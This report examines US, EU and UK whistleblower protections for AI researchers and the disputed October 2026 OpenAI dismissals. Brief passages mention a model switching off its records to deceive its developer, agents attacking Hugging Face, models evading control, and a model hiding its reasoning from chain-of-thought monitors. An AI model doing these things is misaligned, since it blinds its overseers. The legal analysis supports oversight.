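An insider who reports a danger to the government can lose her job even if she takes no money for the information. American employers can usually fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so she needs a statute that covers her, the kind of information she has and the person she tells. Suppose the researcher whose model helped her make a biological weapon in a test reports the result to the authorities before the launch, and the company fires her for it. Her managers had judged the test inconclusive, and the company's published safety policy let them go ahead, so the launch broke no law. She is hard to protect because most American whistleblower laws concern lawbreaking.

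### California

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law. It covers reports to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with the violation. The section applies to every industry, but it doesn't protect a researcher who has no violation to report.

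SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, created new duties, and any employee can report a violation of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million breaks the law if it departs from its own published safety framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might soon be killed or seriously hurt. If the launch had breached the company's safety framework, the researcher could have reported it as ordinary lawbreaking.

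For dangers that involve no violation of law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

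The researcher fits this definition unusually well, since she tests for such dangers and a biological weapon could easily hurt more than 50 people. A colleague in payroll who passed on her result would have no protection. Neither would a tester whose model gave expert help with ordinary explosives, no matter how many people the explosives might kill.

The evaluator whose model switched off its records has a harder case. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer is a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt, but only if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Her customer tasks were part of a test, so the company could argue that no incident occurred. She might do better to report a risk that the model will evade control, if she can give reasonable grounds for expecting it to cause catastrophic harm.

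Under the enacted text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the researcher may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or another covered employee who can investigate. The company may not use a contract to prevent this, so her confidentiality agreement doesn't stop her. If the company fires her, she can sue for damages and seek a court order against it. If she wins, it may also have to pay her legal fees. The state can add a fine of up to $10,000, but that is only 0.002% of a company's annual revenue of $500 million, so the lawsuit is a much greater deterrent.

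Even if she keeps her job, her report may achieve nothing, and the launch could go ahead on schedule. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

### New York and Illinois

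The researcher would have broader protection in her company's New York office. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report an activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the activity is illegal. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that a serious threat to one person can be enough.

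A New York employee must normally try to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably expects managers to destroy evidence. The researcher has already told her manager. If the company fires her, a court can order it to give her back her job and lost pay, and to pay punitive damages if it acted maliciously.

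State laws protect mostly reports of lawbreaking, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which describes New York as the only exception. Illinois is also an exception. Its statute, as quoted by LawAI, protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. But state employment laws generally apply where the employee works, so neither state's law would normally help someone in San Francisco.

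### Trade secrets

A company can also sue an employee for revealing its trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because the company keeps it secret. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from such claims, and from prosecution, if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

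The last condition excludes the researcher because she suspects no violation. SB 53 may stop the company from enforcing her confidentiality agreement, but California can't widen a federal immunity. Her best protection is to disclose as little as possible. The fact that a model failed a biological test may not be a trade secret, but the details of how the company trained it probably are.

### When a company lists its shares

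The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this can include staff of listed companies with AI products. Google's and Meta's employees have had this protection for years. Employees of xAI and Anthropic gained it in 2026, when xAI's parent SpaceX and then Anthropic listed their shares, but OpenAI is still private.

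Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee who suffers retaliation can get back her job and lost pay with interest, but she must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and also applies to private companies. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that it protects only people who reported to the SEC before their employer retaliated. Paul Somers had complained only to senior managers, so the act did not protect him.

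Neither act protects someone for warning about danger alone. As with a complaint to the SEC, the researcher would need to show that she reasonably believed the company had deceived investors. She is more likely to be able to show this if the company is listed, because listed companies make many more formal statements to investors. But when a company discloses its risks, as Anthropic does in 93 pages of risk factors, there is less deception to report.

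### The European Union since August 2026

A danger that is lawful in California may breach the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which include helping people to make biological weapons. If the researcher's company launches the model in the EU without dealing with her result, she could report this as a violation to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from such developers, order them to reduce a risk and fine them.

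Article 87 of the Act, which began to apply on the same day, extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations. Before then, an AI insider had to connect the report to another law the directive covers, such as one on product safety. The Commission's AI Office had already opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The directive covers many people besides employees, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, suppliers' staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they may go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, confirm receipt of a report within seven days and reply within three months, which is far too slow when the warning concerns a launch three weeks away.

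The directive also protects people who go public if an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can reveal trade secrets if this is necessary to expose the breach.

Each EU country carries out the directive through its own laws, so remedies differ between countries. An employee in San Francisco would struggle to use those laws against her American employer. She could send the AI Office her result, but she might have to rely on California law to keep her job. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU. British law protects employees who report that someone's health or safety is in danger. It sometimes also protects those who tell the press, provided they don't act for personal gain.

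### The bill in Congress

No US federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who warn about AI dangers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) would do so. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

S.1792 covers present and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. They could report security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, AI-related violations of federal law, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at work with authority to act.

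The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Dangers that could cause harm only in speculative or improbable circumstances didn't count. The researcher has a good case because the test result is specific, the launch is in three weeks and the harm could be terrible. Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade would probably be too general.

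#### The "failure to appropriately respond" clause

The law for federal employees protects whistleblowers who report a danger. S.1792 also requires that the company failed to respond appropriately to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, support the bill but want Congress to delete this requirement. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, that nobody knows what an "appropriate" response is, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic measure.

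The first objection is a little too strong. S.1792 also protects reports of conduct that someone *reasonably believes* to be a violation, so the researcher wouldn't have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. But she would still have to wait for the company to respond. If her managers promised a further review and didn't finish it until the day after the launch, she couldn't easily tell when she was allowed to go to a regulator. Deleting the clause would do companies little harm, because a confidential report hardly hurts a firm that has dealt with the danger properly.

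#### Remedies and waivers

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it hadn't decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs.

Under S.1792, no contract could waive these rights, and no company could force a whistleblower into arbitration before she sought relief. The bill would have given Sarah Wynn-Williams a public hearing if Meta had punished her for an AI-related report to Congress, but it wouldn't have protected her book, because it doesn't cover statements to the public. Gitau and colleagues say that an employee may not know that a contract is unenforceable. They want a ban, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, on agreements that discourage reporting.

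#### Progress

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups sent the committee's chairman a letter supporting it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But on 14 July a vote to open debate on that bill failed, 50–46. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate's Democratic leader cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, so the vote shows little about support for whistleblowers.

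In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating what to include in the final defence bill. If it leaves the amendment out and doesn't pass S.1792 separately, the bill will lapse when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to start again with Democrats in control of both chambers.

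Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the protections California's employees already have. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress removed the duties in SB 53 without creating equivalent ones, employees would have fewer violations to report under state law. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has been reworking it so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

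### What companies promise

OpenAI (2026) announced a revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. The policy allows staff to raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company rules, and forbids retaliation. It also recognises their right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's Attorney General. Staff can use an anonymous hotline, which OpenAI opened in April 2024, the same month Daniel Kokotajlo resigned and refused to sign the company's exit contract. A hotline therefore does not guarantee that a company welcomes criticism.

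Anthropic made a broader promise about public statements in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. The policy also let staff anonymously report breaches of it to the officer in charge, with a route to the board if the complaint was about that officer. But the researcher's company obeyed its policy, so a channel only for reporting breaches would not help her. The promise about non-disparagement clauses also doesn't commit Anthropic to keep employing someone who criticizes it.

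Google, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against people who report suspected violations of the law or company rules. These codes suit complaints about fraud or harassment better than concerns that a lawful model is too dangerous. In August 2025 xAI wrote in its risk framework that employees could raise concerns about imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. This covers some dangers that break no law, though xAI could dispute whether a threat is imminent.

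Outsiders have had little chance to compare AI companies' full whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its policy in full. AIWI has campaigned for the others to do the same. If they did, a researcher choosing between two job offers could see which company would let her speak.

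#### Who investigates?

OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and "certain issues" may go to the board's audit committee. Many people on these teams presumably own OpenAI shares, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside investigator.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* does require the largest companies to let covered employees report anonymously through an internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must update the employee each month on its investigation and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. These requirements make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report, but the researcher has only three weeks, so the launch could come before the first update.

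An employee may use the anonymous channel if she reports in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for her belief. LawAI points out that someone who honestly misread a test could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the law if the company punished her.

#### Do the promises bind, and do staff know of them?

American courts sometimes treat a promise in a staff handbook as part of the employment contract. Companies often add a disclaimer to prevent this, and they can usually rewrite the policy. SB 53 may make some promises more dependable, because a large developer that includes its reporting rules in the safety framework it must publish could face a penalty of up to $1 million for ignoring them.

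Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. Greenberg Traurig describes workplace notices, equivalent information for new and remote staff, and a yearly written notice that employees must acknowledge. An acknowledgement proves that an employee received the notice, but it is weak evidence that she would know a year later which office to call or whether she is covered.

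### Gaps in the protection

The table shows where the researcher could take her result without losing legal protection, assuming that each law applies at her place of work.

| Law | Tells a government agency | Tells her manager | Posts it on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No, because no law is broken | No, for the same reason | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, usually after telling her employer | Yes | No |
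| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | Only if investors were deceived | Only if investors were deceived | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if investors were deceived and she told the SEC | Only if she had also told the SEC | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if the launch breaches EU law | Yes, on the same condition | Sometimes |
| S.1792 (not yet law) | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same condition | No |

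#### Public statements

No American law in the table protects an employee who posts a warning on X, and courts have not protected disclosures to newspapers either. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for talking to a reporter. California forbids employers to punish staff for political activity. That might help someone who publicly campaigns for an AI law, but it would be a weak defense for someone who reveals a confidential test.

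Gitau and colleagues propose protecting employees who go public if other channels have failed, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably expect a report to be futile or to lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover classified information. The condition about retaliation is probably too generous, because many employees could reasonably expect retaliation. Federal employees already have a version of this protection, although Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting protection on overnight flights.

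#### Unvested equity

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. Neither Dodd-Frank nor S.1792 expressly includes equity in back pay. Courts have sometimes compensated employees for lost shares, but in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages.

Suppose the researcher earns a salary of $300,000, loses her job after eight months and wins her case two years later. S.1792 would double her $600,000 in lost salary to $1.2 million. Over those two years, 3,200 of her shares would also have vested, worth $640,000 at $200 each. If the court counts them as back pay, that amount doubles too, adding $1.28 million. (These sums ignore interest and anything she earned elsewhere.) More than half of the possible award therefore depends on whether the shares count as back pay, which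 the bill doesn't specify. Gitau and colleagues would settle this by adding the words "equity or equity-like compensation".

#### Outside evaluators and contractors

Many people who test frontier models don't work for the companies that develop them. An early version of SB 53 protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to a California Assembly analysis. S.1792 would cover a contractor whom the AI company pays directly, but it would not clearly cover someone employed by an independent laboratory that tests a model under a partnership agreement.

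An AI company can't dismiss an evaluator who works for an outside laboratory, but it can end the laboratory's access to its models, and the laboratory may then have no work for her. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who receives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) offers a precedent, since the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections to employees of a listed company's contractors. Finding a remedy is harder, because a court can more easily order a company to rehire an employee than order it to trust an outside laboratory.

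#### Visas

After losing her job, a foreign employee on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Double back pay awarded two years later can't undo the move, so whistleblower protection does less for her than for a colleague whose right to stay doesn't depend on the job. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending, if she credibly shows that retaliation endangered her status. Someone facing an ordinary dismissal might file a weak complaint to gain time, so officials would need to check the evidence quickly.

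### The case for narrow protection

Another argument against a broad whistleblower law is that rivals or attackers could exploit leaked secrets. OpenAI cites national security as a reason for still forbidding the disclosure of trade secrets, except in legally protected reports. If the law's standard of danger were vague, employees might go to the authorities whenever they lost an argument over a launch. Managers might then show test results to fewer people, and the company would lose some of its best internal critics.

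Narrow laws are also easier to pass, and they protect more people than broad laws that never take effect. LawAI thought SB 53's whistleblower protections were drafted to avoid controversy, and the governor signed the bill a year after vetoing the more ambitious SB 1047.

These are good reasons to restrict who may receive confidential information, but much weaker reasons to restrict which dangers people may report. If the researcher reports her result to a secure government office, no rival gets the model's weights and no terrorist learns how to get around its safeguards, whether the danger threatens 40 people or 60. LawAI suggested protecting only reports made through an official channel, which would meet many of the industry's objections. But the office that runs the channel would need experts who can judge a disputed test within days, and the power to delay a launch. If it can only file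 her report, the researcher will have a much stronger reason to go to the press.

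## How can retaliation be told from discipline for leaking?

A law against retaliation helps an employee only if a court can work out why her employer fired her. Companies are allowed to fire people who leak secrets, and people who warn about dangerous AI models usually handle secrets. A company can therefore punish a critic and call it discipline, though an employee who did leak can also call herself a whistleblower. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and the two sides still disagree about the reason.

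### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working through a problem. People can read these notes to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In summer 2026, Balesni proposed that AI companies agree not to build models that hide this reasoning.

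After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. METR evaluates whether people could lose control of AI systems. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation and says he complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help analyse the records.

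On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times. Some of them had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same hour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

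The table combines what the three told the Journal with their posts on X, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The last column lists records that could help settle each dispute.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher was reportedly given | Researcher's reply | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job | His surviving messages |
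| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | The permission and the document he sent |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The mailbox's access log |

OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It alleged that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with the outside evaluator. It told the Journal that the use of Signal was not the only reason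 for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the mailbox in itself.

OpenAI has not publicly said what information was leaked, who received it or which rules the researchers allegedly broke. The three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That may be true, but the setting destroyed evidence that could have shown whether the researchers broke the rules.

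The researchers haven't proved their account of OpenAI's motives either. Korbak believes he was fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. But at least 350 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone just for signing it. The three researchers had done much more than sign a letter, though, so OpenAI could have tolerated mild criticism and still punished them for theirs. The researchers also have a personal interest in being seen as whistleblowers rather than leakers, and OpenAI has the opposite interest.

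thezvi observed that most outsiders who discussed the firings believed the researchers. OpenAI's threats over vested equity in 2024 are a good reason to distrust its assurances, but they can't tell anyone what Balesni sent to Greenblatt.

#### What has happened since

On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it had fired them for it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter also described a warning from two OpenAI employees months before the attack on Hugging Face. The two had allegedly said that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and executives had replied that testing had to move quickly. If so, OpenAI had an embarrassing record to defend, but that doesn't show why it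 fired anyone in October.

In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him wishes the explanation was just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The company could have honestly suspected the wrong people, in which case the dismissals would be unfair but not retaliation.

On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end such work, but it didn't. However, all three researchers complained that the new arrangements fell well short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

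### Two earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded the investment fund Situational Awareness, says he sent some OpenAI board members a memo after a major security incident, warning that the company's protection against foreign spies was "egregiously insufficient". The company reprimanded him, searched his work files and, in April 2024, fired him for leaking. Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired* reports that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for human-level AI. He had shared it with three outside researchers, and says he had checked it for sensitive information first and that colleagues often asked for feedback this way. OpenAI said only that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

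OpenAI may have had motives besides the memo for firing Aschenbrenner. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds that OpenAI fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, after the same investigation. Still, Aschenbrenner says he knew which document the company objected to, so a neutral reader could compare that document with what OpenAI had already made public.

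In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. The Wall Street Journal reported the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. If the accusation is true, her opposition to the launch doesn't excuse her conduct. Companies rarely publish personnel complaints, so outsiders have even less evidence than in a dispute about leaking. It would help to know whether anyone had complained about her before she objected to the product.

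### How courts handle mixed motives

Lawyers call a false reason for a dismissal a *pretext*. But an employer can also have two real reasons, as when an employee broke a rule and her warning angered her managers. Whistleblower laws differ in how they treat such cases.

Under the "contributing factor" test, the employee must first show that her protected report probably played some part in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her even without the report. California's SB 53 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act both use this test. Gitau and colleagues consider it best practice, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act now before Congress includes it.

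Employees seldom have written proof that a manager acted out of revenge. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require them to prove retaliatory intent. The bank had dismissed a research strategist who said that its traders had pressed him to skew his reports. He needed to prove only that his complaint had contributed to the dismissal.

The burden of proof can decide a case. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired the employee even if she had said nothing. If she had to prove that the company would have kept her, she would lose. Under the contributing-factor test, she wins as long as her report played some part in the firing, because 60% falls short of the clear and convincing proof the company needs.

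Courts look closely at timing. A dismissal a week after a report is suspicious, while one two years later usually isn't. But in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an employer may go ahead with a step it was already considering when it learned of a complaint. So the date the employer first suspected misconduct can matter as much as the date of the dismissal.

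Judges also compare the employee with colleagues who broke the same rule but hadn't reported anything. In *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999), a case about a federal employee, an appeals court considered how the agency treated such colleagues, how strong its evidence of misconduct was, and whether the officials involved had a motive to retaliate. An AI company would have trouble justifying firing a critic for using Signal if it let her teammates use the app.

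Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer could rebut it with evidence. They take the idea from California's SB 497, which already creates such a presumption.

### A case with dates

Suppose the researcher whose model helped her to make a biological weapon works in California, and the following happens:

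- **10 February:** She emails a confidential test plan to her personal account so that she can work on it at home, which the company's policy forbids.
- **2 March:** She reports her test result to the state's Attorney General.
- **5 March:** Her manager learns about the report.
- **9 March:** The security team starts searching her email.
- **13 March:** It finds the test plan.
- **18 March:** The company fires her for sending it.

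In the previous two years, the company had caught eight other employees sending files to their own accounts. It warned seven of them and fired the eighth, who had passed a file to a rival.

SB 53 protects her report, because assessing such risks is her job and she had good reason to think the model dangerous. Her manager knew about the report before the search began, and the company fired her 13 days after he found out. Unless the company had some other reason to search her email, her report very probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show that it would have fired her anyway. She did break the rule, but she would probably win, because seven of the eight earlier offenders kept their jobs and the eighth had done something worse.

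In a different version of the case, an automatic alert leads the security team to open its investigation on 16 February. The team finds that she sent the plan to a rival's recruiter, and the company has fired all four people who previously did the same. She still reports her result on 2 March and loses her job on 18 March. The timing looks just as bad, but the company now has a strong defence because it began investigating before she reported anything and gave her the same penalty as the others.

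A 90-day presumption would run until 31 May and help her with the first stage in both versions. It wouldn't decide the second stage, because the company could still prove that it would have fired her anyway. An employee who expects to be fired might rush to make a report to gain the presumption, and a company might wait until 1 June to fire her. She could still sue if it did, but she would have to prove the connection between her report and the firing herself.

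Taking documents can cost a whistleblower money even if she wins. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age discrimination case, an employer discovered after firing a woman that she had copied confidential papers. The Supreme Court let her claim continue, but held that such a discovery can prevent an employee from getting her job back and that back pay generally stops on the day of the discovery. If courts follow that rule in an AI case, an employee who copies far more than she needs to prove a danger could lose much of her compensation.

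### When a company investigates its critics

A company investigating a leak has a duty to find out what happened. If the suspect has embarrassed the company, it also has an interest in finding her guilty, because that would discredit her, warn her colleagues and help the company in court. The company has this conflict of interest even if its security staff are honest, particularly if their managers are the people she criticised.

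The company's conflict of interest affects whom it investigates as well as what it concludes. Suppose 60% of its staff have broken a confidentiality rule in the past year, mostly by using an unapproved app. If the company searches the phones of five critics, it will find three offenders on average, even if critics are no more careless than anyone else. The violations would be real, but choosing to search critics could still be retaliation.

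Companies can't stop investigating, because some employees may be spying on them, as prosecutors allege in the case of the recorder hidden at OpenAI. Companies may also have a safety reason to keep a design like Astra's secret. Jakub Pachocki worried that the news report about it could start a race to build models that people can't monitor, and competitors could join that race sooner if they learned exactly how such a model worked. A company would be reckless to wait months for an outside panel before cutting off a suspected spy.

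The company could instead suspend the suspected leaker's access at once, keep paying her, and let someone else decide whether to fire her. Her shares should continue to vest during the suspension, because otherwise the company could punish her by delaying the decision.

### What would settle these disputes

**Written reasons** would commit the company to an accusation. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing. A letter on the day of dismissal should name the rule, the date and the information involved, so that the employee can respond and the company can't easily change its story. Courts often treat changing explanations as a sign of pretext. The company can give any secret details to the employee and her lawyer in confidence. A written reason can still be a pretext, so someone has to check it.

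An **outside investigator** could tell retaliation from discipline by reading the document Balesni sent, examining the log of the executive's mailbox and comparing the three researchers' penalties with earlier ones. She would need the company's disciplinary files, private interviews with staff and the right to publish her conclusion. Hiring an outsider isn't enough by itself. The outside inquiry that cleared Altman to stay in March 2024 gave employees no confidential way to tell investigators what they knew, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Even a good investigator might never recover the deleted Signal messages, and could only estimate how OpenAI would have treated less critical employees.

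**Agreed rules for talking to evaluators** would prevent some disputes. METR isn't a government agency, and SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among those who can receive an employee's protected report. In their October letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody "has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories, such as model architectures. Good rules would also cover which apps to use and how long to keep messages, because a record protects both the employee and the company.

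Clear rules can still discourage people from speaking. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new assessors, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't complain to Apollo about her managers without OpenAI knowing they were in contact. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The limit on publishing is a sensible protection against rumours, but employees also need a confidential way to reach the assessors and a written promise that OpenAI won't punish them for using it.
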